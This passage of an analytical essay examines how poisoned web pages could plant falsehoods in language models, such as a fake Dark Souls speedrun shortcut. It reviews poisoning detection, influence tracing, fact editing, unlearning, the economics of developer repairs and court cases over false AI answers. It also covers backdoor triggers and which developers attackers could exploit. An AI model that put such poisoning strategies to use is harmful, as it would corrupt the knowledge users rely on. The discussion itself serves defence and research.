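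For images, the guarantee is much weaker when the task is harder. Levine and Feizi could guarantee at least half of the answers against more than 500 added or removed images for handwritten digits, which models learn easily, but against only nine for small photographs of animals and vehicles.

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, proposed a general reason for this. They conjectured that if the best possible learner needs *n* clean examples to get an answer right, the number of poisoned examples any defence can tolerate in a training set of size *N* is at most proportional to *N*/*n*. Other things being equal, a task that needs ten times as many clean examples can tolerate only a tenth as much poison.

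One of the cases for which Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture resembles learning obscure facts. It involves *m* unrelated items, where knowing the answer for one doesn't help with the others. A learner must therefore have seen an item to know its answer, and the amount of poison it can tolerate is proportional to *N*/*m*, the average number of examples per item. A speedrunning shortcut is similar, because general knowledge of the game isn't enough to find it. If the analogy holds, no method can fully protect a fact that the corpus barely covers. However, they proved the conjecture only for simple classification problems, and a language model may be able to use related knowledge to reject an absurd claim.

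In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) have since used voting to protect a language model that chooses which software tool to use for a task. They split 50,000 training examples into 500 parts and trained a copy of a one-billion-parameter model on each. In the median test case, an attacker would have had to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the models choose a particular wrong tool.

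One processor running the 500 models in turn took 150 seconds to answer a question instead of 0.3. A company could run the models at once, but it would need hardware for all of them for each question. Training only the last few layers of each model made answers about six times faster, but the proportion of correct choices fell from 67% to 54%.

Longer answers are harder to guarantee, because a change to one word affects everything after it. In another experiment, Ghitu and Wicker trained 20 models on people's preferences between chatbot answers. With the basic voting method, they could guarantee on average only about the first six tokens of an answer against one changed example, and less than one token against nine. Full directions for a speedrun would be far too long to guarantee this way.

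Voting can still help when the guarantee no longer applies. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data with a known attack, the highest success rate against a single model was 48.9%. The same attack succeeded 5.7% of the time against the corresponding group of 20 models.

All of these groups began as copies of one pretrained model and separated only in later training. If that model had already learned a false shortcut from the web, every voter would start with the same mistake. To protect against planted web pages, a developer would have to pretrain each voter on a separate part of the web, which would leave each with much less knowledge, and then run all of them to answer each question. A company seems unlikely to do this for a topic like *Dark Souls*.

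### Whether a public poison yields its own detector

vidarh's argument on Hacker News, that developers can use any public poisoning method to train a detector, is convincing when the poison has a recognisable pattern. Fendley and colleagues distinguish attacks that insert a fixed string, such as "cf", from those that depend on a concept or a style of writing. A program can search for a fixed string, and gibberish from crawler traps has statistical habits that ordinary prose lacks. *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for collections of captioned images, looks for patterns that suspicious examples have in common. It suppressed the poison in tests with 19 different attack set-ups, without needing to know how much there was. It also removed some genuine examples from collections that contained no poison.

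Developers sometimes use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. When Graf and colleagues tested this, the rewriting removed the harmful signal from nonsense strings and repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of the planted false claims survived. This is to be expected, because a good rewrite preserves what a page means, including the false claims used in topic poisoning.

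*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives further evidence that ordinary-looking poison is hard to find. The researchers mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 harmless ones in a set of mathematics problems for post-training. They tried three programs that look for unusual text and a language model that judged each example's quality. Most versions of these filters found none of the poison. The attack is only partly comparable to topic poisoning, because it was meant to extract private data and did not depend on teaching the model falsehoods.

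Planted falsehoods may be even harder to detect on a subject with no trusted reference. A developer could generate a million false sentences about games and still be unable to train a useful detector on them, because the sentences might have nothing in common except being false. A detector trained on one known hoax may recognise other copies of it, but it gives little help with a different hoax.

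Without knowing anything about the subject, a developer can still look for signs of a coordinated campaign, such as hundreds of similar pages appearing in the same week. This works less well on a topic so small that a handful of pages can corrupt it.

### What strict filters do to rare topics

As vidarh argued, mistakenly discarding a few per cent of the clean text hardly matters in a corpus of billions of pages. But if a subject has only 20 pages, discarding the three best could remove the only accurate description of a route.

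A filter can easily remove more genuine pages than false ones, because false pages are rare. Suppose a developer has a million documents on obscure subjects, of which 1,000 are deliberate fakes. A filter that catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly removes 5% of the rest would delete 900 false documents and almost 50,000 genuine ones.

Some filters are especially likely to misjudge unusual material. A classifier that scores pages by their resemblance to Wikipedia may give a low score to a speedrunner's notes, which are full of abbreviations and frame counts. A language check may discard a page in Scots because Scots is not quite English and is not among the other languages the program can identify. Carlini and colleagues quote a warning from Birhane and colleagues, who studied the contents of LAION-400M, that careless filtering is "likely to censor and erase marginalized experiences".

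Carlini and colleagues also mention trusting an image and its caption only if they appear together on many different websites. A similar rule for text would make popular subjects safer, since an attacker would have to plant the same claim in many places. But it would also reject a true account of a trick that one speedrunner discovered and described on a single forum.

A developer who deletes everything doubtful about *Dark Souls* speedrunning may end up with a model that has almost no information about it. Users who ask that model for a route might then get a reply that it has no information, or an invented route. Either way, people who ask only chatbots would not learn the real route, which is the outcome kibwen intended with the second plan.

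## Repairing a model that has learned something false

Suppose a player reports that a chatbot keeps recommending a *Dark Souls* shortcut that does not exist. The developer first has to confirm the error, which requires someone who knows the game or is willing to try the route. It also helps to ask the chatbot the same question many times in different words, because a mistake that turns up once in fifty attempts may not be worth tracing.

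Next, the developer can switch off web search and ask again. If the shortcut disappears, the chatbot probably got it from a page it retrieved, and the developer can block that page without changing the model. If the shortcut remains, the model either learned it in training or made it up. A made-up shortcut is more likely to change between attempts, but this is only a rough guide, since Tian and Rizoiu's poisoned model also gave different numbers of arson arrests. An older version of the model can provide better evidence. If it finished training before the fake pages appeared and never mentions the shortcut, those pages are a likely cause.

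### Tracing the error to its source

The simplest way to look for the source is to search the training corpus for the chatbot's own words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the Olmo models, whose training data is public. The tool finds the longest stretches of an answer that also appear word for word in the training data, discards the common ones, and shows up to ten documents for each of the rest. Because the researchers sorted the text in advance, the tool can search 3.2 billion documents in about 4.5 seconds.

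If the search turned up 40 forum posts from the same week, all describing the fake shortcut, the developer would have good evidence of a campaign. But a match proves only that a passage was in the training corpus, and Liu and colleagues warn against taking it as proof that the passage caused the answer.

Exact matching also fails when the model rephrases what it learned. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. Each new name broke a long match into short fragments that many files shared, so the true source no longer ranked first. The same problem would arise if a chatbot described a route in its own words. An ordinary keyword search handles rephrasing better because it ranks documents by the words they share with the question and answer, in any order, and gives rare words more weight.

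Influence estimates try to identify the passages that actually affected the answer. Every passage changes the model's parameters slightly during training. An influence estimate compares that change with the one that would make the answer more likely, and if they point in the same direction, the passage probably contributed. The standard formula for the influence of a training passage *z* on an answer *q* is

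influence(*z*, *q*) = ∇*L*(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

Here *L* is the loss, which is higher the worse the model predicts a text. The gradient ∇*L* gives how much the loss changes when each parameter changes slightly, and the matrix *H* describes how the gradient changes as the parameters change. Nobody can compute the inverse of *H* exactly for a large language model, so researchers approximate it.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, applied an approximate influence method to a model with 8 billion parameters and all 365 million passages of its training data. They compared it with a keyword search on about 5,400 facts. The keyword search returned a passage stating the fact among its first ten results 84.5% of the time, compared with 51.5% for the influence method. The researchers then trained the model for one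 more step on each retrieved passage. Passages chosen by the influence method raised the probability of the answer more than two and a half times as much as those chosen by the keyword search.

The passages that most affect a model's answer about a fact often don't state that fact. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) found the same in much smaller models trained on Wikipedia. Among the ten most influential sentences for a fact such as "Paris is the capital of France", only 19% on average mentioned both Paris and France, and 66% mentioned just one. Some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23."

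This makes influence estimates hard to use as proof that a particular page caused an error. Chang and colleagues also traced their model's wrong answers to 1,592 questions. For 28.5% of them, the method found a passage supporting the model's answer, and many of those answers were acceptable alternatives. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor when the answer key listed him as a comedian. For most of the remaining questions, the model seems to have guessed from partial information. Developers who trace a false answer will often find that no false page caused it.

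For a planted shortcut, a keyword search is probably more useful than influence estimates, because the developer already knows what claim to look for. It also needs far fewer computing resources. The index that Chang and colleagues built for their influence estimates took up 87 terabytes, for a training corpus far smaller than those of today's leading models. The only conclusive test is to remove the suspect pages, retrain the model and ask it the same question. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, used about 5,700 hours of processor time on checks of this kind.

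### What a repair has to achieve

Before changing the model, the developer should decide which tests the repaired version has to pass. It should stop recommending the shortcut when the player asks the original question, which *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) calls efficacy. The correction should also carry over to reworded questions and to tasks that use the fact indirectly, such as planning a whole run. It should hold when a user keeps disputing it, and persist after the next round of training.

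The repair should also leave the rest of the model's behavior unchanged, which researchers call specificity or locality. A developer would test the model on other routes in *Dark Souls*, other games, and some general knowledge and reasoning tasks. As in Tian and Rizoiu's experiments, the developer should also compare the repaired model with one that has had the same amount of extra training without the correction.

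### Retraining without the false pages

The most thorough remedy is to delete the false pages and pretrain the model again. A model that was never trained on the fake shortcut has nothing to repeat, however the player words the question. The removal also seems to last. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* pretrained models on data filtered to remove material about biological risks, then trained them on 300 million tokens of papers on the subject. The models improved, but were still noticeably worse at it than models pretrained on unfiltered data.

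Retraining works only as well as the search for false pages. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, point out that any poison the developer misses goes into the new model too, so retraining can bring a backdoor straight back. Topic poisoning may be more forgiving. Take a topic with 200 true documents and 50 false ones, and suppose the developer finds 40 of the false ones. The false share drops from 20% to

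10 / (200 + 10) ≈ 4.8%,

and the true documents may then be enough to settle the answer. But if the poisoner invented a trick that no true page contradicts, the ten remaining documents have no competition.

Deleting the pages that state a claim and retraining doesn't always stop a model from learning it. Sindlinger and colleagues tested this on 3,221 facts that were reasonably well covered in Wikipedia. One of their models got about 660 of them right. They removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both halves of a learned fact, along with many that mentioned only one, and trained a second model from scratch. The second model missed only 261 of the facts the first had learned.

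This probably makes retraining look worse than it would be for a fake shortcut. The models had to pick answers from a list, and a model can often guess a person's birthplace from their name. Guessing the details of a made-up shortcut would be much harder. The automatic search may also have missed sentences that used other names for the same thing.

Pretraining a large model again is far too expensive to justify for a single topic. But developers train new models anyway, so if they wait for the next one, they only have to pay extra to find the bad pages and keep a list of them so that the next crawl doesn't bring them back. Until then, the existing model will keep giving the false answer.

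### Further training on the truth

A quicker option is to write correct documents and continue training the existing model on them. Unlike someone planting pages on the web, the developer can make sure the model trains on these documents last.

The best evidence on how deeply such training works comes from an experiment that planted falsehoods instead of correcting them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters. For each falsehood, they had a language model write 40,000 varied documents, such as news articles and textbook chapters, that treated it as true. One falsehood was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F.

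The trained models usually applied the planted claims in practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and they also did so in estimates several steps removed from the original fact. Most of the falsehoods persisted when the researchers told the model that its training had included something false, and when a second model argued against them for four turns. The exceptions were mainly claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a different law of gravity.

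If training can replace a true fact with a plausible falsehood, it should also be able to replace a fake shortcut with the real route. The correction would probably be easier, since it would be consistent with the true material the model had already learned. Slocum and colleagues found that the variety of the documents mattered a great deal and that rephrasing the same statement gave weaker results, so a developer would need more than a few copies of one guide.

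The documents are easy to generate, but making them correct may not be. Somebody has to supply the correct route, and for an obscure game the people who know it may be the ones who planted the fake. The researchers also had to mix in 40,000 ordinary web pages and put a special tag at the start of each generated document. Without these steps, the model tended to bring up the inserted fact in response to unrelated questions.

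Repairing a model is harder when it has learned false things about many topics. According to *REPAIR* (2025), further training corrects a small number of facts well, but correcting a larger number makes models forget other things and give conflicting answers.

### Editing the stored fact

Researchers have also tried to correct facts without training on new documents. One method, ROME, treats a fact as a link from a subject to an answer, such as from "France" to "Paris". It finds a part of the model that helps make the link and calculates a small change to the parameters there, so that the same subject leads to a different answer. Changing one fact this way takes very little computing power.

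A small number of such edits can hold up well. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied ROME to a model that generates text by gradually refining a whole passage rather than writing one word at a time. After 100 edits in a row, about 99% of the corrections still worked. Two versions of the method scored 84% and 89.5% on tests of whether the corrections carried over beyond the original prompt.

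Each edit moves the model a little further from its original state, so problems appear as edits accumulate. In *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025), ROME and a related method, MEMIT, worked well up to about 100 successive edits but markedly worse by 500. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) made 4,000 edits to two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. With earlier methods, the models lost many of the corrections, and their general abilities tended to decline.

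Newer methods can handle more edits. *EvoEdit* (2025) made 10,000 edits to an 8-billion-parameter model and reports better results than its rivals on all five of its measures, including how well the corrections generalised and how fluently the model wrote. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026) also made 10,000 edits and found that the performance of every older method it tested depended heavily on how many edits were applied at once. It claims that its own method is more stable. Researchers tend to present their own techniques favourably, but this progress makes it riskier for an attacker to rely on corrupting many small details. A campaign that corrupted 1,000 of them would have overwhelmed the early editing methods but might not overwhelm the latest ones.

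Real corrections are more varied than the ones in most of these tests. In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) collected more than 500,000 questions from changes made over five months in 2024 to Wikidata, a public database of facts. They concluded that editing methods handled updates on this scale poorly. Retrieval could do better, as could ordinary further training followed by merging, which combines the parameters of several versions of a model.

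An edit can also be shallow, changing one aspect of a fact but not what follows from it. Slocum and colleagues often saw this when they tried AlphaEdit, a leading editing method, on the same falsehoods they had planted with documents. After a developer edited out the fake shortcut, the chatbot might answer a direct question correctly but still include the shortcut in a plan for a full run. A ten-step route is also awkward to express as a link from one subject to one answer.

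### Unlearning the false pages

Unlearning methods are meant to turn a trained model into the one the developer would have had without certain training examples, using far less compute than retraining. Researchers developed many of them to help companies comply with privacy laws, which can require deleting a person's data. They also seem well suited to removing poison, at least when the developer knows which documents to remove.

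Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods and found that none consistently did as well as retraining from scratch. The conditions were generous, because they gave each method a list of exactly which examples were poisoned and up to 10% of the computing power of the original training. They tested the methods on an image classifier and on GPT-2, an early language model, which they trained to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. In the main experiments, they poisoned 1.5% of the examples.

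The results varied with the type of poison. In one test, 750 poisoned images meant to make the classifier worse at everything lowered its accuracy to 81.7%. Continuing to train it on clean images raised this to 87.7%, close to the 89.2% that retraining achieved. Another method, which runs training in reverse on the poisoned examples, reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance. When the poison instead trained GPT-2 to give a chosen answer to reviews containing a trigger word, such as "Disney", no method removed the backdoor.

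Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons why poisoning is hard to undo, which they checked in simpler models. Poisoned examples seem to change a model more than ordinary ones do, so undoing the change takes more computing power. They also seem to change it in a direction that clean examples hardly affect, so training on more clean data doesn't reverse the change. This fits Tian and Rizoiu's finding that further training on other countries failed to remove a false capital. A developer who wants to remove the fake shortcut should therefore train on text about that part of the game, not just on more text.

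Later work mostly confirms that unlearning is unreliable, though it has also produced some improvements. *MUBox* (2025) found that the success of unlearning in removing known poison from an image classifier depended heavily on the attack and the setting. Real developers would rarely have a complete list of the poisoned examples, and *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) notes that existing methods get rapidly worse when the developer has identified fewer than 80% of them. Schoepf and Foster designed a method for this situation that cut the average accuracy lost to unlearning from 5.68% to 1.41%.

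An attacker can make unlearning take more computation. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes poisoned examples whose removal introduces so much error that the developer has to retrain the model. This attack requires careful calculation, so speedrunners writing fake guides are unlikely to manage it.

None of the experiments by Pawelczyk and colleagues involved a false fact, and GPT-2 is tiny by today's standards, so their results may not carry over to topic poisoning in a large chatbot. Even perfect unlearning would only make the model answer as if it had never seen the fake guides, and on an obscure game that answer might also be wrong. *RapidUn* (2025) pairs each poisoned answer with a clean replacement. This makes unlearning more like further training on the truth, so the developer again needs to know the right answer.

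### Repairs that cover topics nobody chose

Editing, unlearning and further training on a subject all require somebody to notice that the subject needs attention, and so do some corrections made at answer time. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) describes a system that takes the model's draft reply, looks up related entries on a list of things the model should not reveal, and rewrites the reply if it reveals one of them. A developer could adapt this to falsehoods by adding the fake shortcut to the list. Adding the entry would take very little work and leave the model unchanged, but somebody would have to write one for each falsehood.

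kibwen's argument is strongest against repairs of this kind, since nobody at an AI company is likely to write an entry about *Dark Souls*. General repairs don't depend on anyone choosing the topic. If a developer improves a chatbot's web search to get better answers about medicine or programming, the same search may find an honest speedrunning guide.

Kandpal and colleagues found that retrieval helps most with rare facts. The chatbot can use a new page as soon as the search engine finds it, and rewording the question usually doesn't matter as long as the search still returns the page. However, Thede and colleagues note that retrieval adds to the cost of every answer and works less well on questions that require combining several facts.

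Retrieval also leaves the false answer in the model's parameters, so the chatbot can still give it when it doesn't search. Even when the model retrieves the right page, it may not keep to the correction. When Slocum and colleagues put their false claims in Llama's written instructions instead of training it on them, the model used the claims in practical tasks but often abandoned them when challenged. If a model treats a retrieved guide the same way, a player who insists that the fake shortcut exists may be able to make it abandon the right answer.

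Another general repair is to teach the model to say that it doesn't know. A developer can ask it thousands of questions with known answers, note which ones it gets wrong or answers differently each time, and then train it to decline questions like those. The training data doesn't have to include *Dark Souls*. If it works, the model becomes more cautious about every obscure subject, and the correction doesn't depend on how a question is worded.

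Training a model to recognise its own uncertainty is much better suited to guesses than to planted falsehoods. A model that has learned the fake shortcut well may give it as confidently as a true answer. Slocum and colleagues examined how models internally represented the claims planted in them and found that plausible ones often resembled genuine knowledge, while claims that contradicted basic facts about the world were easier to tell apart. The training might therefore stop a model from repeating an absurd claim, such as that watering a brick makes a house grow, but not from recommending a believable shortcut.

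Training a model to decline when it is unsure may help more when a campaign has only partly succeeded. Some of Tian and Rizoiu's models were split almost evenly between the true capital and the false one, and a cautious model could decline to answer there. But it will also decline some questions it could have answered, including those about obscure facts that the models in Calderon and colleagues' tests recalled only after working through the question.

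### When the web is wrong too

Retrieval is least reliable on the topics where poisoning is easiest. The fake guides in the training corpus may still be online, and if the subject is a data void, a search will return those same pages. Retrieval can also add errors to a good model's answers. A model that had never learned the fake shortcut would repeat it after retrieving three forum posts that recommend it, just as several chatbots repeated Thomas Germain's claims about hot dogs.

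A developer can limit searches to trusted sources, such as Wikipedia and established newspapers, but those seldom describe speedrunning routes. When asked about the shortcut, the chatbot would have to rely on either anonymous forum posts or what it learned in training, and the same people may have corrupted both. It could tell the player that it had found only unverified posts, or it could decline to answer. It could give the real route only if the search engine ranked an honest guide above the fakes.

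## Which developers have reason to repair a low-value topic

kibwen assumed that no developer would pay to correct a chatbot's answers about *Dark Souls* speedrunning. A simple rule helps to test this. A developer has a financial reason to repair a topic when

*q* × *e* × *L* > *C*.

Here *q* is the number of questions users will ask about the topic before a new model replaces the current one, and *e* is how much the repair would lower the error rate. *L* is the developer's average loss from one wrong answer, and *C* is the cost of the repair.

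Suppose players will ask 200,000 questions about a game, and a $5,000 repair would lower the share of wrong answers from 35% to 5%, so *e* is 0.3. The repair would prevent 200,000 × 0.3 = 60,000 wrong answers, so it pays for itself if each one costs the developer more than about 8.3 cents. At one cent each, the repair saves only $600, and at ten cents it saves $6,000. If a customer is worth $50 in future profit, the developer breaks even when one wrong answer in 600 drives a customer away. These figures are invented, but they give a sense of scale.

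For speedrunning a single game, 200,000 questions is a generous guess. If players asked only 2,000, each wrong answer would have to cost the developer more than $8 to justify the same repair.

The cost of a repair also includes finding the error. Suppose checking a topic costs $50, and one obscure topic in 1,000 is corrupt. A developer who checks topics at random will spend about $50,000 to find each corrupt one. Waiting for complaints is much cheaper, so errors that nobody reports will probably stay. But a poisoner who wants to lower trust needs users to notice the errors, and some of those users will complain.

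### When visible errors make repair worthwhile

An error costs the developer little if nobody notices it. Suppose a noticed error costs 50 cents on average and an unnoticed one costs nothing. If one user in fifty notices, the average cost of an error, *L*, is one cent, and the developer in the example leaves the topic alone. If one in five notices, *L* is ten cents, and the repair pays for itself. Two premises of the Hacker News argument are therefore in tension, because the developer has more reason to fix errors when more users notice them.

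The poisoner can avoid a repair if the damage falls on AI in general rather than on the developer that gave the wrong answer. Suppose each wrong answer costs AI companies 20 cents in total, because the user relies less on every chatbot afterwards, and the companies split the loss by market share. A developer with a tenth of the market loses two cents per wrong answer, or $1,200 over 60,000 wrong answers. This is less than the repair would cost, so the developer doesn't make it, although the industry loses $12,000. A developer with half the market would lose $6,000, which is more than the cost of the repair, and would make it. The strategy should therefore work better against many small developers than against a few dominant ones.

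If the player instead blames one chatbot and switches to a rival, the first chatbot's developer bears the whole loss and trust in AI in general does not fall. That would be the worst result for the poisoner. Switching is less attractive if every chatbot recommends the same fake shortcut, which could happen because companies train on much of the same web data. Experiments on trust could test whether people blame the chatbot or AI as a whole.

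### Partial repairs

A developer can often choose how much to spend on a repair, whereas the simple rule assumes it either pays the full price or makes no repair. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, studied this spending choice for a firm protecting information from attack.

In their model, *v* is the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing extra on protection, and *S*(*z*, *v*) is the probability after it spends *z* dollars. Let *D* be the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the probability that somebody attempts one. The firm then chooses *z* to make its net benefit as large as possible:

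net benefit = [*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)]*D* − *z*

Gordon and Loeb assumed that each extra dollar buys less protection than the one before. The firm should keep spending until another dollar would reduce its expected loss by only a dollar. For two broad classes of the function *S*, they showed that the best amount to spend never exceeds 37% of the expected loss *vD* and is usually well below that limit.

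The $5,000 repair looks too expensive by this standard. At ten cents per wrong answer and an error rate of 35%, the expected loss is $7,000, and 37% of that is $2,590. Suppose a $1,000 partial repair, such as making sure that the chatbot's search finds one honest guide, prevented 30,000 of the wrong answers. The developer would save $3,000, for a net gain of $2,000, compared with $1,000 from the full repair. A poisoner should therefore expect cheap partial repairs more often than full repairs or none at all.

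The 37% limit depends on how quickly extra spending improves protection. Under other assumptions, a firm may be justified in spending almost as much as the expected loss. *Gordon-Loeb Model for Investing in Information Security* (2007), published by the Robert H. Smith School of Business at the researchers' own university, reports that empirical tests have at least partly confirmed the model. However, those tests concerned ordinary computer security.

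Another of Gordon and Loeb's results is more helpful to kibwen. Under some of their assumptions, a firm should spend little or nothing on its most vulnerable information, because protecting it costs too much, and should concentrate on moderately vulnerable information. This might apply to a subject on which a few hobbyists can post new fakes as fast as the developer removes the old ones. The developer could sensibly give up on that subject and protect another that has the same potential loss but is easier to defend.

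### Differences between developers

A developer's whole business may depend on a topic that is worthless to other developers. The table gives rough judgements of which developers would have reason to repair a chatbot that recommends a fake shortcut in *Dark Souls*. Open-weight developers publish their models' parameters so that anyone can download and run the models.

| Developer | Likely loss from the error | Cheapest likely repair |
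|---|---|---|
| Seller to businesses | Almost none, unless a customer works in games | Wait for the next model |
| Consumer assistant | Slight annoyance among players | Improve web search |
| Search company | Some damage to its reputation for finding reliable pages | Rank the fake pages lower |
| Open-weight developer | Almost none | Leave corrections to users |
| Public or national-language project | Almost none, unless the error concerns its own language | Ask volunteers or public institutions for better text |
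| Specialist provider of game guides | Severe | Have its own experts correct the answer |

Developers that sell to businesses come closest to ferguess_k's picture of a company that doesn't care about anime. Even a conscientious one may struggle to earn anything from a cleaner training corpus. In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Anderson uses an example from economics to explain why bad security products drive out good ones. A used-car market has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers will pay at most the average, $2,000, so the owners of good cars have no reason to sell. Similarly, a company shopping for an AI model can test it on its own tasks but can't check thousands of obscure subjects, so it is unlikely to pay extra for a developer's claim to have cleaned the training data on them.

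Developers of consumer assistants have a stronger reason to get entertainment right than developers who sell mainly to businesses, since most messages on ChatGPT's consumer plans are unrelated to paid work. Any single game may bring in few questions, but a subscriber who gets bad answers about ten hobbies has a reason to leave. If a developer sells the same model to businesses and the public, a repair made for one group also reaches the other.

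Open-weight developers have the least control over an error after releasing a model. They can publish a corrected version, but they can't change the copies people have already downloaded. They may also earn nothing when somebody runs a copy, in which case they lose only some reputation from a wrong answer. But anyone with the parameters can try to repair them. A group of honest speedrunners with the skill and computing power could train and share a corrected copy.

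The rule fits public projects only if *L* includes harm to the public as well as lost revenue. If a government pays for a model so that people can use AI in a small language, bad grammar in that language defeats the purpose, however little money is at stake. Such a project may have strong reason to make a repair but lack the $5,000 or the fluent speakers to do it.

### Errors that companies have and haven't repaired

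Google's response to Thomas Germain's hot-dog championship is more informative than DuckDuckGo's correction of the rabies hoax, because the championship was a worthless subject. On 15 May 2026, after Germain's BBC report, Google reworded the definition of spam in its spam policies to include attempts to manipulate the AI answers in its search results. A site that breaks the policies can lose its place in those results.

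Google's motive probably had little to do with hot dogs, though the update looks like the repair of a trivial error. *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the BBC had found similar tactics in search answers about medical supplements and retirement finances. It is unclear how much Google changed apart from the wording. The company told reporters that it was only clarifying rules it already enforced, and PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) also found no new rules in the update.

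Google has also declined to repair a much more serious error. In 2026 AI Mode, its chatbot-style search, gave a serious criminal allegation when people asked why a German doctor had left his hospital job. The allegation came from proceedings against a different man. Search Engine Journal's *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* reports that the doctor sent Google a detailed explanation in late August. In mid-September Google replied that it would take no action, and it didn't change its position after a formal legal demand the same day. On 24 September the Regional Court of Aachen ordered Google to stop spreading the claims.

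This case supports the premise about neglect better than anything in the Hacker News thread. Google knew about the error, which was far more harmful than a fake shortcut, and the court thought Google could easily have checked it by comparing the answer with its sources or putting the doctor's objections to its own AI. However, nobody had planted the false claim. We also can't tell from one refusal whether Google weighed the costs or somebody mishandled a complaint.

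Few users would have found the mistake themselves. *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* cites research by Pew, a polling organisation, in which people clicked a link inside Google's AI summary in only 1% of the searches that showed a summary. Search companies have a reputation to protect, but errors that users never check do it little damage.

### How the law can raise the cost of an error

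Rules about who pays for a mistake can change how companies behave. Anderson describes a survey in which the pattern of cash machine fraud depended on who was liable. When a customer disputed a withdrawal, American banks had to prove the customer wrong, whereas in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively.

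Anderson writes in *The Threat* that "when Alice guards a system and Bob pays the cost of failure, things break." A player who loses an evening to a fake shortcut is in Bob's position, and a court is unlikely to make the chatbot's developer compensate the player. Developers face legal risk mainly when a chatbot makes a false claim about a real person or company.

#### Defamation in the United States

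American courts have so far given developers only limited reason to worry about liability for false answers. ChatGPT told one user that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled money from a gun-rights organisation. Walters sued OpenAI and lost in May 2025. Mondaq's *When ChatGPT Lies* gives two of the Georgia court's reasons. The court held that a reasonable reader wouldn't take the claim as fact, because OpenAI warned users that answers might be inaccurate. It also found that OpenAI had not been negligent, after an expert for the company testified that OpenAI led the industry in trying to reduce such errors.

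Both reasons weaken the incentive to repair any particular topic. A warning costs almost nothing and leaves the false answer in place. A company can show that it works hard to reduce errors in general without having corrected any specific one, though ignoring a complaint may make that defence harder to use. Mondaq advises people who sue to gather evidence that the error was repeated and that the company knew about it.

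A Delaware case may turn out differently. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Google because its AI had falsely accused him of sexual assault and invented a criminal record for him. In July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026) explains that she could have dismissed it only if Starbuck had no claim even if his allegations were true. She left the effect of Google's warnings for later in the case, so the ruling does not establish that Google is liable.

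Starbuck says Google's AI reported giving false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that he could hardly call its AI unreliable about him and also rely on it for this number. Adams accepted the figure only as something Starbuck might later prove. If it is right, even a loss of one cent per user would total about $28,000, well above the cost of the repair in the earlier example.

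#### German courts and planted claims

Google faces a greater risk in Germany. On 28 May 2026 a Munich court temporarily barred it from repeating its AI summaries' false claims linking publishers to subscription scams. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual, because the court held Google directly responsible. Google had argued that users could check the sources. The court replied that the summaries would be pointless if people had to check them all, according to Semafor's *German court rules on Google AI liability*.

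The Aachen court followed this reasoning in the doctor's case and set fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. If a repair costs €5,000, a 2% chance of the maximum fine is enough to justify it. Google can still challenge the order. Google settled the Munich case before a higher court could rule, so other courts have little binding guidance.

In June, by contrast, a Berlin court treated Google's AI summaries as a new kind of search result, not as Google's own statements. A perfume company had complained that the summaries named its brands next to links to cheaper imitations, but the court found no trademark infringement.

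The answers in the Munich and Aachen cases made connections that none of the sources contained, whereas the Berlin summary accurately repeated what other websites said. Like the Berlin summary, a chatbot that repeats a planted falsehood may be summarising a false page correctly, and Google could argue that it had only passed on somebody else's claim. Even if courts accepted this, they might still hold the company responsible once somebody had told it about the error. A developer would then have a reason to respond to complaints but little reason to look for planted claims before receiving one.

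#### Data protection and the AI Act

People in the EU can also demand corrections under data protection law, which requires personal data to be accurate. The law doesn't cover facts about fictional characters, such as an anime character's birthday. In April 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained that ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI had replied that it could block answers about the person but couldn't correct the date alone.

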